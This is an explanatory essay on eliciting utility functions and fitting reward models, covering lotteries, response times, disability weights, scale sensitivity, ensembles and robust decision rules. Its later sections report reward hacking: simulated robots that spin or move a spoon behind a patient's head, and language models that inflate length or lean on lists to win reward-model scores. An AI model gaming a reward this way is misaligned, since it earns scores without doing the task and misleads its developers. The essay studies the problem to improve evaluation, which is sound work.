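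The comparison between higher- and lower-ranked outcomes may also be a demanding test of motivation, because most of the outcomes involved saving lives. A person might prefer to save the larger of two groups but still write the best possible essay for either. Equally good essays wouldn't prove that the person had no preference, or that the preference would have no effect on whom they chose to save.

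Other kinds of behaviour may follow the utilities more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted ranking may therefore help predict what a model recommends, even when it doesn't predict how well the model performs tasks. Donation advice is close to one of Järviniemi's examples, the comparison of charities. To test the ten-to-one figure in the same way, researchers would have to vary the number of lives each charity saves and find the point at which the recommendation changes.

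## What further questions would narrow the possibilities?

One way to measure a trade-off is to vary the number of lives until a recommendation changes. Ranking the options doesn't measure it. Similar questions can help with the person who always prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. If water is at 0 and tea is at 1, coffee could be anywhere in between. Asking again, allowing "neither" as an answer, or choosing the next pair carefully won't show where coffee falls, because a consistent respondent will only confirm the order.

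### Lotteries

Suppose we offer this person a choice between coffee for sure and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise. If they value lotteries at their expected utility, the lottery's utility is p. Choosing the coffee therefore shows that coffee's utility is at least p, and choosing the lottery shows that it is at most p. The table shows how the range of possible values narrows if coffee's utility is 0.7 and we always set p to the middle of the remaining range.

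| Chance of tea | Choice | Remaining range for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Coffee | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3/4 | Lottery | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5/8 | Coffee | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 11/16 | Coffee | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 23/32 | Lottery | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

Five answers to lottery questions about a drink narrow its utility to 1/32 of the original range, and ten would narrow it to about a thousandth. With 12 drinks, ten lie between the best and the worst, so narrowing each of them to 1/32 would take 50 lottery questions. Comparing all 66 pairs of drinks without lotteries would give only their order.

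This works less well when people make mistakes. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If two answers to the same question agree 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, each answer is wrong about 11 per cent of the time. All five answers would then be right only 55 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the later questions are closer to ties.

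Chen and Liu instead fit a utility function to all the answers at once. They set the utility of the lotteries' smallest cash prize to 0 and that of the largest to 1. They assume that more money is never worse, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last, and that utility doesn't rise too steeply. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each lottery's score is its expected utility divided by σ, the amount of noise. They estimate σ along with the utility function.

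The model's predictions depend on the utility function only at the sums that appear in the lotteries. Chen and Liu prove that, if the lotteries are varied enough and the best estimate of σ is finite, all the best-fitting functions have the same values at those sums, though they can differ in between. Suppose the lotteries pay only $0, $50 or $100, and the best fit gives $50 a utility of 0.7. The utility of $25 could then be anything from 0.35 to 0.55, provided the limit on steepness allows it. The lower figure comes from a straight line between $0 and $50, and the upper one from extending the line between $100 and $50 down to $25, since a higher value would make utility rise faster above $50 than just below it. So we can't tell whether this person should take $25 for certain or a 45 per cent chance of $100. Adding lotteries that pay $25 would help more than repeating the old ones.

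The assumptions can also hide a clear preference. Suppose someone always chooses an even chance of $0 or $100 over a guaranteed $50. If extra dollars never add more utility than earlier ones, $50 must have a utility of at least 0.5 on a scale where $0 is 0 and $100 is 1, so no permitted function gives the gamble a higher expected utility. By Chen and Liu's results, the best fit then has infinite noise, and the model predicts that this person is equally likely to choose either option.

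### Distorted probabilities

The lottery method also assumes that a 90 per cent chance of tea counts for exactly nine times as much as a 10 per cent chance. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. For gains, they estimated that a typical participant gave a chance p the weight

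w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The table shows how this changes the utility of coffee for someone who finds it exactly as good as the lottery.

| Chance of tea in the lottery | Coffee's utility if chances count in full | Coffee's utility with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Even if a respondent with these weights answered every lottery question without error, the halving search would still end at the wrong number. We can't correct everyone's answers with the same fitted curve, because people differ in how they weigh probabilities.

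Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann–Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed questions in which the weights cancel out. Suppose someone finds these two gambles on a coin equally good: $100 for heads and $20 for tails, or $124 for heads and $10 for tails. If h is the weight they give to heads, then

h·(u(124) − u(100)) = (1 − h)·(u(20) − u(10))

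Next, we replace the $100 with $124 and ask how much heads would have to pay in the second gamble to make the two equally good again. If the answer is $152, then h·(u(152) − u(124)) equals the same right-hand side. The step from $100 to $124 therefore adds as much utility as the step from $124 to $152, whatever h is. Repeating the question gives a series of sums equally spaced in utility. But each question uses the previous answer, so an early mistake affects all the later sums.

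### Decisions that people already make

People also face lotteries in their ordinary work. A doctor who treats a suspected heart attack once the risk passes some threshold reveals how bad they consider missing a heart attack compared with treating someone who isn't having one. Laidlaw and Russell give the similar example of deciding whether to convict someone. A person who convicts whenever guilt is at least 90 per cent likely treats convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

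To find the threshold, we need cases close to it. If a judge acquits everyone whose guilt is at most 20 per cent likely, convicts everyone whose guilt is at least 99 per cent likely, and never sees a case in between, a wrongful conviction could be anything from a quarter as bad as a wrongful acquittal to 99 times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions we need is inversely proportional to both the margin of error we allow and how common cases near the threshold are. Making the estimate twice as precise therefore takes about twice as many observed decisions, but only one more question in the halving search. However, observed decisions avoid the problem that people may respond differently to described risks than to experienced ones.

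The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so a judge who cares a lot about both can have the same threshold as one who cares little about either. We also need to know how likely the judge thought guilt was in each case. Suppose an overconfident judge requires 95 per cent certainty to convict, but feels that certain when the evidence supports only 80 per cent. A researcher who uses the correct probabilities will conclude that the judge considers a wrongful conviction four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, rather than 19 times as bad.

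### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to infer preferences without assuming a particular shape for the noise in choices. Without response times or assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies can mislead. For example, a diner might usually choose a familiar restaurant but gain more on average from a new one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the same can happen with gambles if a person's attitude to risk varies from day to day.

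Suppose a larger momentary difference in utility always leads to a faster choice. The table shows how many times two people chose A and B within different time limits, out of 100 choices each.

| Time limit | First person: A, B | Second person: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30, 10 | 5, 25 |
| 4 seconds | 50, 25 | 30, 35 |
| None | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |

If A is ahead at every possible time limit, as it seems to be for the first person, the theorem shows that A's average utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the distribution of the noise. The choices made within two seconds are those in which the difference exceeded some size, even though we don't know what that size was. If A leads at every limit, then for any size v, A is ahead by more than v at least as often as B is. The average difference in utility is

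∫ [P(A ahead by more than v) − P(B ahead by more than v)] dv

taken over all v from zero upwards, so it can't be negative.

For the second person, B leads among the fast choices and A among all choices, so we can't use the theorem to rank them. The same is true of the diner, who would choose the new restaurant quickly on evenings when it was 3 units better and the familiar one slowly when it was 1 unit better. The response times would give us reason not to conclude that the familiar restaurant is better, but they wouldn't show that the new one is. If the new restaurant were only 1.1 units better on its good evenings, the order of the response times would be the same, but the familiar restaurant would be better on average.

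Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the preferred option always passes the test if the noise is symmetric, as it is in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. A researcher who believes one of these models can therefore use the test and, with enough data, reach the same conclusions about which option is preferred, while also being protected if the model is wrong.

If we assume symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose the traveller compares a plain week in Rome with two alternatives, 100 times each. They choose a week in Rome with free breakfast 98 times and a week in Tokyo 76 times. The Bradley–Terry model would rank the Rome week with breakfast above the Tokyo week, but the Rome week with breakfast may win so often only because it shares random errors with the plain week.

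We compare the alternatives by how long the 50th-fastest choice of each one took. With symmetric noise, the momentary difference is above its average in half of the comparisons, and those comparisons produce the fastest choices of the better option. The 50th-fastest choice therefore took about as long as a choice would at the average difference. If that choice took 3 seconds for Rome with breakfast and 1.5 seconds for Tokyo, Tokyo has the higher utility.

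This comparison assumes that the same difference in utility leads to the same response time for every pair. That could fail if one description takes longer to read. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) examines more generally what we can infer about a hidden quantity from response times, under different assumptions about how the two are related.

### Do response times improve predictions?

In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report that *Time Will Tell* (2021), the published version of the first study, correctly predicted 80.7 per cent of the snack choices that it hadn't used to estimate preferences. They then applied the method to two existing lottery experiments, one in which 60 people made 960 choices each and another in which 30 people made 200 each. They ranked the lotteries by comparing each with a single reference lottery, then predicted the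 choices between the others.

The response-time method predicted 76 per cent of these choices in the first experiment and 72 per cent in the second. The best of four standard methods predicted 60 and 59 per cent. The standard methods assumed a particular formula for the utility of money and estimated each person's attitude to risk, so they couldn't rank the lotteries as freely as the response-time method could. Some of the improvement may come from this freedom and not from the response times. A fairer test would also fit a separate Bradley–Terry score for each lottery to the same choices.

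The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would choose each lottery, which required an extra assumption about the noise. The average error was 21 percentage points in the first experiment and 26 in the second. At least one standard method did better in each experiment, but no single method did better in both. The method also requires people to make the same choice many times, which is rare outside experiments.

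### Response times for reward models

Developers who train reward models usually have only one or a few answers for each pair, and the people answering work at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for such data. It ranks each person's comparisons by response time and fits a utility function in which faster choices have larger utility differences, as closely as possible. It never compares one person's times with another's, and it doesn't assume how much faster a choice becomes when the utility difference doubles.

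The model ranks the comparisons in a group by strength of preference. The probability that a comparison is the strongest is proportional to exp(d), where d is the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The model then removes the strongest comparison and repeats the calculation for the rest. An imaginary comparison with a difference of zero always comes last, so the model also learns that the chosen option should have the higher utility. If a group contains a single comparison, the probability of ranking it above the imaginary one is exp(d)/(exp(d) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore mix comparisons with and without response times.

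In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83 per cent as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. But when Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from MultiPref, a set of comparisons of language-model answers by 227 people, the reward model did not improve. They suggest this was because the recorded times included other tasks, such as writing a justification for each choice.

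Agreement between people was more useful. Each comparison in MultiPref has four judgments, and treating stronger agreement as a stronger preference raised a reward model's score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. But people can agree because a small advantage is easy to see. Although using agreement helped the model choose the better answer more often, we can't check whether the differences between the rewards it assigns match how much people care, because nobody knows the true utilities of the answers.

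### What "ten times better" adds

We could also ask people how strong their preferences are. If someone says that coffee is half as far above water as tea is, we can place coffee at 0.5 after one question. With more options, we need only enough accurate graded comparisons to connect them all.

The main difficulty is that people use numbers differently. Suppose one respondent values three projects at 1, 10 and 100 and reports the ratios between them correctly. Another has the same values but reports the square root of every ratio, so 10 becomes about 3.2 and 100 becomes 10. The second respondent's answers are still consistent, because 3.2 times 3.2 is about 10, and they would be with any other power. Checking whether the answers multiply correctly therefore can't show whether someone is exaggerating or understating the differences.

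Part of the disagreement between the researchers who valued 15 pieces of research could come from how widely they spread their values. Raising all of Fin Moorhouse's ratios to a power of about 2.5 would widen their range from 5.1 to 12.6 orders of magnitude, the same as Gavin Leech's, without changing the order of the items. Some disagreement would remain, since the researchers also ranked some items differently.

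A lottery question can check how someone uses numbers. If someone says A is ten times as valuable as B, with getting nothing counted as zero, they should value a certain B as much as a 10 per cent chance of A. If they do, they are using the numbers as intended. If they need a 30 per cent chance, their answer implies that A is only about 3.3 times as valuable. Distorted probabilities wouldn't explain the discrepancy if this person weighs chances like Tversky and Kahneman's typical participant, who gave a 30 per cent chance a weight of about 32 per cent.

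Another option is to ask only which of two differences is larger. If the step from water to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea, coffee's utility is above 0.5. With three drinks, this narrows the scale only modestly, but many such answers about closely spaced options can narrow it much further. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences identifies a utility function up to its unit and zero point.

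Labels such as "slightly better" and "clearly better" require less precision than numbers, but people may still draw the line between them in different places. MultiPref includes such labels, and ResponseRank compared them only within each person's answers. Using them raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the labels were noisy, and that an uneven split between "slight" and "clear" left few useful pairs to rank.

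### Tying the scale to death and full health

Some decisions require a scale with a fixed meaning. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world's population loses to each illness and injury. It counts a year of life lost to early death as 1, and a year lived with an illness as that illness's disability weight, a number between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). If an illness has a weight of 0.2, five people living with it for a year together lose as much health as one person who dies a year early.

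Joshua Salomon and colleagues estimated these weights for 220 health states in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people's health and said which person was healthier. A Thurstone model turned the answers into scores, which gave the order of the states and the spacing between them. But the scores had no natural unit and didn't show how any state compared with death.

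The online survey therefore also asked respondents to compare two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other prevented a larger number from getting a lifelong, nonfatal illness. Respondents said which programme produced the greater benefit to the population's health. If they were evenly divided when the second programme helped 2,000 people, the nonfatal illness was half as bad as death and had a weight of 0.5. Salomon and colleagues used these answers to convert the scores for all the states into weights, assuming a straight-line relationship between a state's score and the logarithm of weight/(1 − weight).

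The highest weights were 0.76 for acute schizophrenia and 0.71 for severe multiple sclerosis, while 58 states had weights below 0.05. These low weights depend heavily on the assumed relationship. The number of people helped by the second programme ranged from 1,500 to 10,000, so the questions directly tested only weights between about 0.67 and 0.1. Suppose one state has a weight of 0.5 and another, whose severity score is 2 points lower, has a weight of 0.1. Under the assumed relationship, a state another 2 points lower has a weight of about 0.012. If the logarithm of the weight itself followed a straight line, its weight would be 0.02, about 60 per cent higher.

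Answers to the question about programmes also depend on more than how bad the illness is. Someone may believe that saving lives always comes before preventing illness, and choose the first programme even when the second helps 10,000 people. Taken literally, this choice gives the illness a weight below 0.1, although the respondent may consider it terrible.

### Criticisms and revisions

Salomon and colleagues concluded that people in different cultures largely agree about the severity of health problems. Each survey's scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the scores from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Erik Nord (2013), in *Disability Weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, argued that this conclusion overstated international agreement and that the meaning of the weights was unclear. The correlations show that people ranked and spaced the health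 problems similarly. But only the online survey asked about death, so the household surveys provide no evidence that people in those countries would make the same trade-off between preventing illness and saving lives.

The meaning of "healthier" matters because Salomon and colleagues wanted to measure loss of health, not loss of wellbeing. Being unable to have another child received a weight below 0.01, although it can make someone very unhappy. The study's definition allows for this, because a person can be healthy and unhappy. Kristin Voigt and Nicholas King (2014) questioned whether the study should try to separate health from wellbeing. A government that uses the weights to decide which treatments to fund may also care about wellbeing, and would then need more than the study set out to measure.

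Eye specialists objected that the weight for blindness had fallen to about 0.2, from about 0.6 in earlier versions of the study. The older weights came from panels of health professionals and the new ones from the public, so there was no reason to expect them to match. But respondents had only short descriptions to judge from. If a description leaves out an important consequence of an illness, collecting more answers to the same question won't correct the weight.

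The next revision, *Disability Weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 Study* (Salomon et al., 2015), added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The new surveys covered 183 health states, including 18 new ones and 30 with revised descriptions. For states in both studies, the old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992. The answers also changed little when the question described the health problems as temporary instead of permanent.

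However, the weights for some of the states with new descriptions changed substantially. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers added difficulty communicating and its emotional effects to the description. This raised the estimated yearly loss for 100,000 people with the condition from 3,300 to 21,500 years of healthy life. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296.

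## How should one decide when several utility functions still fit?

Asking more questions takes time, so people often have to decide while several utility functions still fit. This can be harmless. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, a host who has all three should serve tea, wherever coffee's utility lies between the other two. Coffee's exact utility matters only for a choice such as coffee now or a chance of tea later.

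Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. To apply the test, we check whether any change to the reward function that leaves the data the same would alter the decision.

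In the game about driving a van to a destination, suppose people compare only complete routes from the same starting point. We could add $1 to the reward for each move towards the destination and subtract $1 for each move away from it. If the van starts ten moves away, every route that arrives gains $10. The comparisons can't reveal this change, but it doesn't matter because the best route stays the same.

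An ambiguity that is harmless in one setting can matter in another. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chances, and someone's decisions show that they value pressing it at 5 on average. A reward function that assigns 10 to X and 0 to Y fits these decisions, and so does one that assigns 0 to X and 10 to Y. If X later becomes 90 per cent likely, pressing the button is worth 9 under the first function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the chances change like this, a reward function inferred from decisions can imply any value for the affected actions. Comparing X and Y directly would help, but such comparisons still don't determine the value of anything that can't happen in the setting where people make them.

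### When the size of a score matters

Developers usually train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score/β)

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes this as a weighted combination of the original model's preferences and the reward model's. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt multiplies their unnormalized probabilities by the same factor, so the normalized probabilities stay the same.

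Doubling every score changes how strongly the trained model favours the better answer. Suppose β is 0.5, two answers are equally likely under the original model, and their scores differ by 1. The trained model then favours the better answer by exp(2) to 1, or about 7 to 1. If we double the scores, the odds become exp(4) to 1, or about 55 to 1. Doubling β as well would restore the original odds, so a developer who adjusts β after looking at the results may never notice the effect of the scale. The scale of Bradley–Terry scores depends on a convention about the amount of noise, so there is no reason to expect the fitted scale to be right for training.

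Halpern and colleagues point out that minor errors have large effects when β is small. If a reward model overstates the gap between two answers by 0.2, the odds between them are wrong by a factor of 1.5 when β is 0.5 and 7.4 when β is 0.1.

Other ways of using the scores are less sensitive to scale. A developer can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which only requires the scores to rank the answers correctly. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, scores a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every score therefore has no effect. In a group of two, the better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether the original gap was 0.01 or 10.

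The table shows which changes to a single reward model alter the result.

| Use of the scores | Add a constant for one prompt | Double every score | Change the gaps but not the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest-scoring answer | No | No | No |
| Standard training with a fixed β | No | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO with groups of two | No | No | No |
| GRPO with larger groups | No | No | Yes |

Scale matters again if developers add up several reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for brevity. Doubling only the brevity scores gives brevity more influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes a variant of GRPO whose results don't change when someone rescales one of the functions. This removes the accidental weighting, but developers still have to decide how much brevity should count.

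### Reward models that learned the wrong thing

Some ambiguities do much more damage than a change of scale. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models for three simulated robots, one that reached for a target, one that fed a patient and one that scratched a patient's itch. They used a known reward function to answer 52,326 comparisons for each task. They then trained one set of robots on the fitted reward models and another on the true reward.

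| Task | Held-out accuracy of the fitted model | Success when trained on the fitted model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training itself hadn't failed. In all three tasks, the fitted model gave higher scores to the robot trained on it than to the more successful one.

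In most of the feeding robot's example clips, the spoon approached the mouth from in front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. Both measures rank a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth above one 10 centimetres in front. But signed distance also ranks a spoon 5 centimetres behind the mouth above one that has reached it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

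In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training clips, and the robot could earn a high score by spinning much faster than it did in any of them. Removing irrelevant information, such as joint speed, greatly improved its performance. It also raised held-out accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the wrong reward function. But accuracy was a poor guide to performance. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5 per cent accuracy that were fitted to less data.

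Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar problem with language models. For each task and model size, they fitted 25 reward models, five from each of five versions of a base language model. The 25 differed only in the random numbers used during training. At the largest size, their accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models with different base versions each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

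Reward models disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best, and those with a different base version gave the chosen summaries much lower scores than the model that had chosen them did. This suggests that the disagreement wasn't only due to several summaries being almost equally good. Training a language model on one of the reward models made the disagreement worse, because it moved the summaries further from those that people had compared.

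### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest average score from five reward models. A larger reward model scored these summaries above the original language model's in 90.0 per cent of cases when the five had different base versions and 87.3 per cent when they shared one. When a single reward model chose the summaries, the figure was 85.3 per cent. The larger model had been trained on the same comparisons and may have shared some of the other reward models' errors. But averaging also had a higher win rate than a single reward model when a separate language model compared each method's summaries with the original model's.

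Averaging did not correct mistakes that all five reward models made. In one set of comparisons, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training on the averaged scores, the language model wrote lists about half the time. In another task, its summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave higher scores to longer summaries, so one could not tell from their agreement that the summaries had become too long.

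A reward function that penalised very long summaries could also have fitted people's answers, but none of the five training runs produced one. Similar training runs can all end up in the same small part of the set of reward functions that fit the data. So although disagreement between runs shows that the data leave something open, the data may still leave it open when the runs agree.

Developers can also use the lowest of the five scores, which sounds safer than the average but depends on the constant that each model happens to add for a prompt. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 11 and 13. The lower scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Subtracting 20 from both of the second model's scores doesn't change its predictions, but the lower scores become −9 and −7, so B wins. The average puts B ahead by 0.5 in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues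 avoided the problem by adding a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Even then, using the lowest score did worse overall than using the average.

These experiments are old, and even the largest of the averaged reward models had only three billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without getting better at its task, is still a challenge according to Pukdee and colleagues (2026). *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews newer remedies, including ensembles whose members share most of one network and models made by averaging the parameters of several others. In one comparison it cites, ensembles whose members differed throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than those whose members differed only in the final layer. This fits the earlier finding that more varied models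 make better ensembles.

Pukdee and colleagues cite several 2025 studies suggesting that a language model learns more effectively from a reward model whose scores vary more. Held-out accuracy can't measure this variation, because doubling every score increases it without changing which response in each pair scores higher.

### Three rules for choosing a flat

The respondent who rated flats for size and location had a weight on size, w, between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose an estate agent has to choose one of three flats for this person without asking anything else. The table shows each flat's utility at the two ends of the range. A flat's regret at a given weight is the best flat's utility at that weight minus its own.

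| Flat | Utility if w = 1/3 | Utility if w = 2/3 | Largest regret | Average utility if w is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5/3 | 7/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 7/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |

**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is (2, 2), which is at most 1/3 worse than the best flat, while either of the others can be 2/3 worse. Yet no weight makes (2, 2) strictly the best, since (1, 3) is better when w is below 1/2, (3, 1) is better when w is above 1/2, and all three are equal when w is exactly 1/2. An agent who chooses (2, 2) is almost certainly giving up a better flat to avoid a larger mistake.

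**Bayesian averaging** assigns each weight a probability and chooses the option with the highest average utility. A uniform distribution leaves all three flats tied. If the average weight on size is above 1/2, (3, 1) wins, and if it is below 1/2, (1, 3) wins, so the agent would choose (2, 2) only to break a tie. The result also depends on which quantity is drawn evenly, as we saw earlier. Drawing the ratio of size's weight to location's gives an average weight on size of about 0.54, so (3, 1) wins, while drawing the inverse ratio makes (1, 3) win.

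The dependence on a distribution is a weakness if the agent has to make one up, but it helps if the agent knows something relevant. If 95 per cent of similar customers had weights between 0.55 and 0.65, an agent following minimax regret would still choose (2, 2), because that rule doesn't depend on how likely each weight is.

**Maximising the worst case** means choosing the option with the highest guaranteed utility. This also favours (2, 2), whose utility is always 2, while either of the others could be worth only 5/3. The rule suits someone who needs above all to avoid a bad result. But it uses only each option's minimum utility, so it would favour (2, 2) over a flat worth 1.99 at one end of the range and 10 at the other.

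Minimax regret has a different drawback: adding a flat that the agent does not choose can change which of the other flats it chooses. Suppose the agent finds a large flat in a terrible location, rated (4.5, 0). It is worth 3 if w is 2/3 and 1.5 if w is 1/3. The largest regret is then 2/3 for (3, 1), 5/6 for the new flat, 1 for (2, 2) and 4/3 for (1, 3). Under this rule, the agent therefore switches from (2, 2) to (3, 1), although the customer's answers have not changed. A defender of the rule could reply that the new flat changes how much the customer might miss out on.

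If the agent can ask one more question, doing so is often better than any of these rules. Asking whether the customer prefers (3, 1) to (2, 2) shows whether w is above 1/2, which is all the agent needs to identify the best of the original three flats. With a uniform distribution and an error-free answer, this raises the average utility from 2 to about 2.17. The agent can weigh that gain against the burden of asking.

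### The unit still matters

All three rules compare amounts of utility calculated with different weights, which requires a common unit that the customer's answers don't provide. So far we have made the two weights add up to 1, but we could fix the weight on location at 1 and let the weight on size run from 1/2 to 2. Each rescaled pair of weights represents the same preferences as before but gives different utilities.

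| Flat | Utility if size has weight 1/2 | Utility if size has weight 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Maximising the worst case now favours (1, 3), and minimax regret leaves (2, 2) and (3, 1) tied. The result of Bayesian averaging changes too. If we draw w uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3 as before but use the new units, (3, 1) scores about 0.08 higher than (2, 2).

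Changing the unit of a single utility function is harmless, but changing the units of several functions by different amounts can affect how they compare. The same difficulty arises when we compare utility between people. One solution is to measure every loss in something with a fixed meaning, such as the extra monthly rent the customer would pay for the better flat. The agent would then have to ask about rent as well as size and location.

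Some conclusions hold whatever units we choose. For example, a flat rated (5, 1) is better than one rated (2, 2) for every weight in the range. When one option is necessarily preferred to all the others in this way, the agent doesn't need any of the three rules.

### Robust optimisation

When the options are investments or insurance policies, the whole shape of a person's utility function for money may be unknown. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) consider every utility function that agrees with the person's choices between certain lotteries and meets general conditions, such as risk aversion. They show how to efficiently find the best decision under several definitions of "best". *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) credits them with founding this approach, known as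 preference robust optimisation.

Suppose a risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed $50 to a 60 per cent chance of $100, but prefers an 80 per cent chance of $100 to the guaranteed $50. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, then $50 has a utility between 0.6 and 0.8. An adviser has to choose for them between a guaranteed $50 and a 70 per cent chance of $100.

One of Armbruster and Delage's methods is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility across all compatible functions is highest. The guaranteed $50 could be worth as little as 0.6, and the gamble is always worth 0.7, so the adviser should choose the gamble.

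Another method maximises the lowest certainty equivalent. An option's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that the person would find exactly as good. This is always $50 for the guaranteed $50, but could be as low as $25 for the gamble. If $50 has a utility of 0.8, a risk-averse person could give $25 a utility of up to 0.7, the same as the gamble's. By this method, the adviser should choose the guaranteed $50.

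The two methods give opposite advice, even though both use the worst case over the same set of utility functions compatible with the same answers. The certainty equivalent has the advantage of being measured in dollars, a unit that stays the same under every utility function. But it isn't right for every purpose, because losing $25 may be trivial to one person and serious to another. Minimax regret doesn't decide between the options here either, because both have a largest regret of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

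Armbruster and Delage's remaining method requires a decision to be at least as good as some benchmark under every compatible function. In the flat example, an agent who used (2, 2) as the benchmark would accept (5, 1) but reject (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the benchmark were (3, 1), the agent would reject (2, 2) and (1, 3). The method protects people from changes that might make them worse off, but it strongly favours whatever they already have.

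*Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* later extended the worst-case approach to options with several attributes, and *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) applied it to the utility functions of several experts as well. A larger compatible set makes the guarantee more reliable but the advice more cautious. If we included every utility function that increases with money, we could recommend a change only when, for every possible sum, it gave at least as high a chance of reaching that sum.

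### What to report

A report of a fitted utility function should let readers distinguish what respondents said from what the researcher assumed. It should give the exact question, the permitted answers, and how often respondents compared each pair. These frequencies matter because, as Pukdee and colleagues show, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs are compared most often when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The scores also provide no direct evidence about pairs that nobody compared, so the report should mark predictions about those pairs as extrapolations.

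Researchers should also state the assumed shape of the utility function, the noise model, any prior, and how they fixed the unit and zero point. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers who fit reward models must either impose such a convention or interpret the scores only as comparisons. If a conclusion changes under another reasonable convention, as the choice of flat did, readers need to know.

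When several utility functions fit the answers, the report should list the preferences they all share and give the range of any other quantity that affects the decision. Confidence intervals can't replace this, because they describe sampling error under one model. The report should also include how often random answers would have passed the consistency tests and whether removing a few answers would change the ranking.

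Held-out accuracy on the original comparisons isn't enough to evaluate a reward model. Experiments by Tien and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest two further checks. Developers can fit several models from different starting points and report how much they disagree about the trained system's outputs. They can also ask people to compare those outputs with the original system's, which can reveal an error that all the reward models share.

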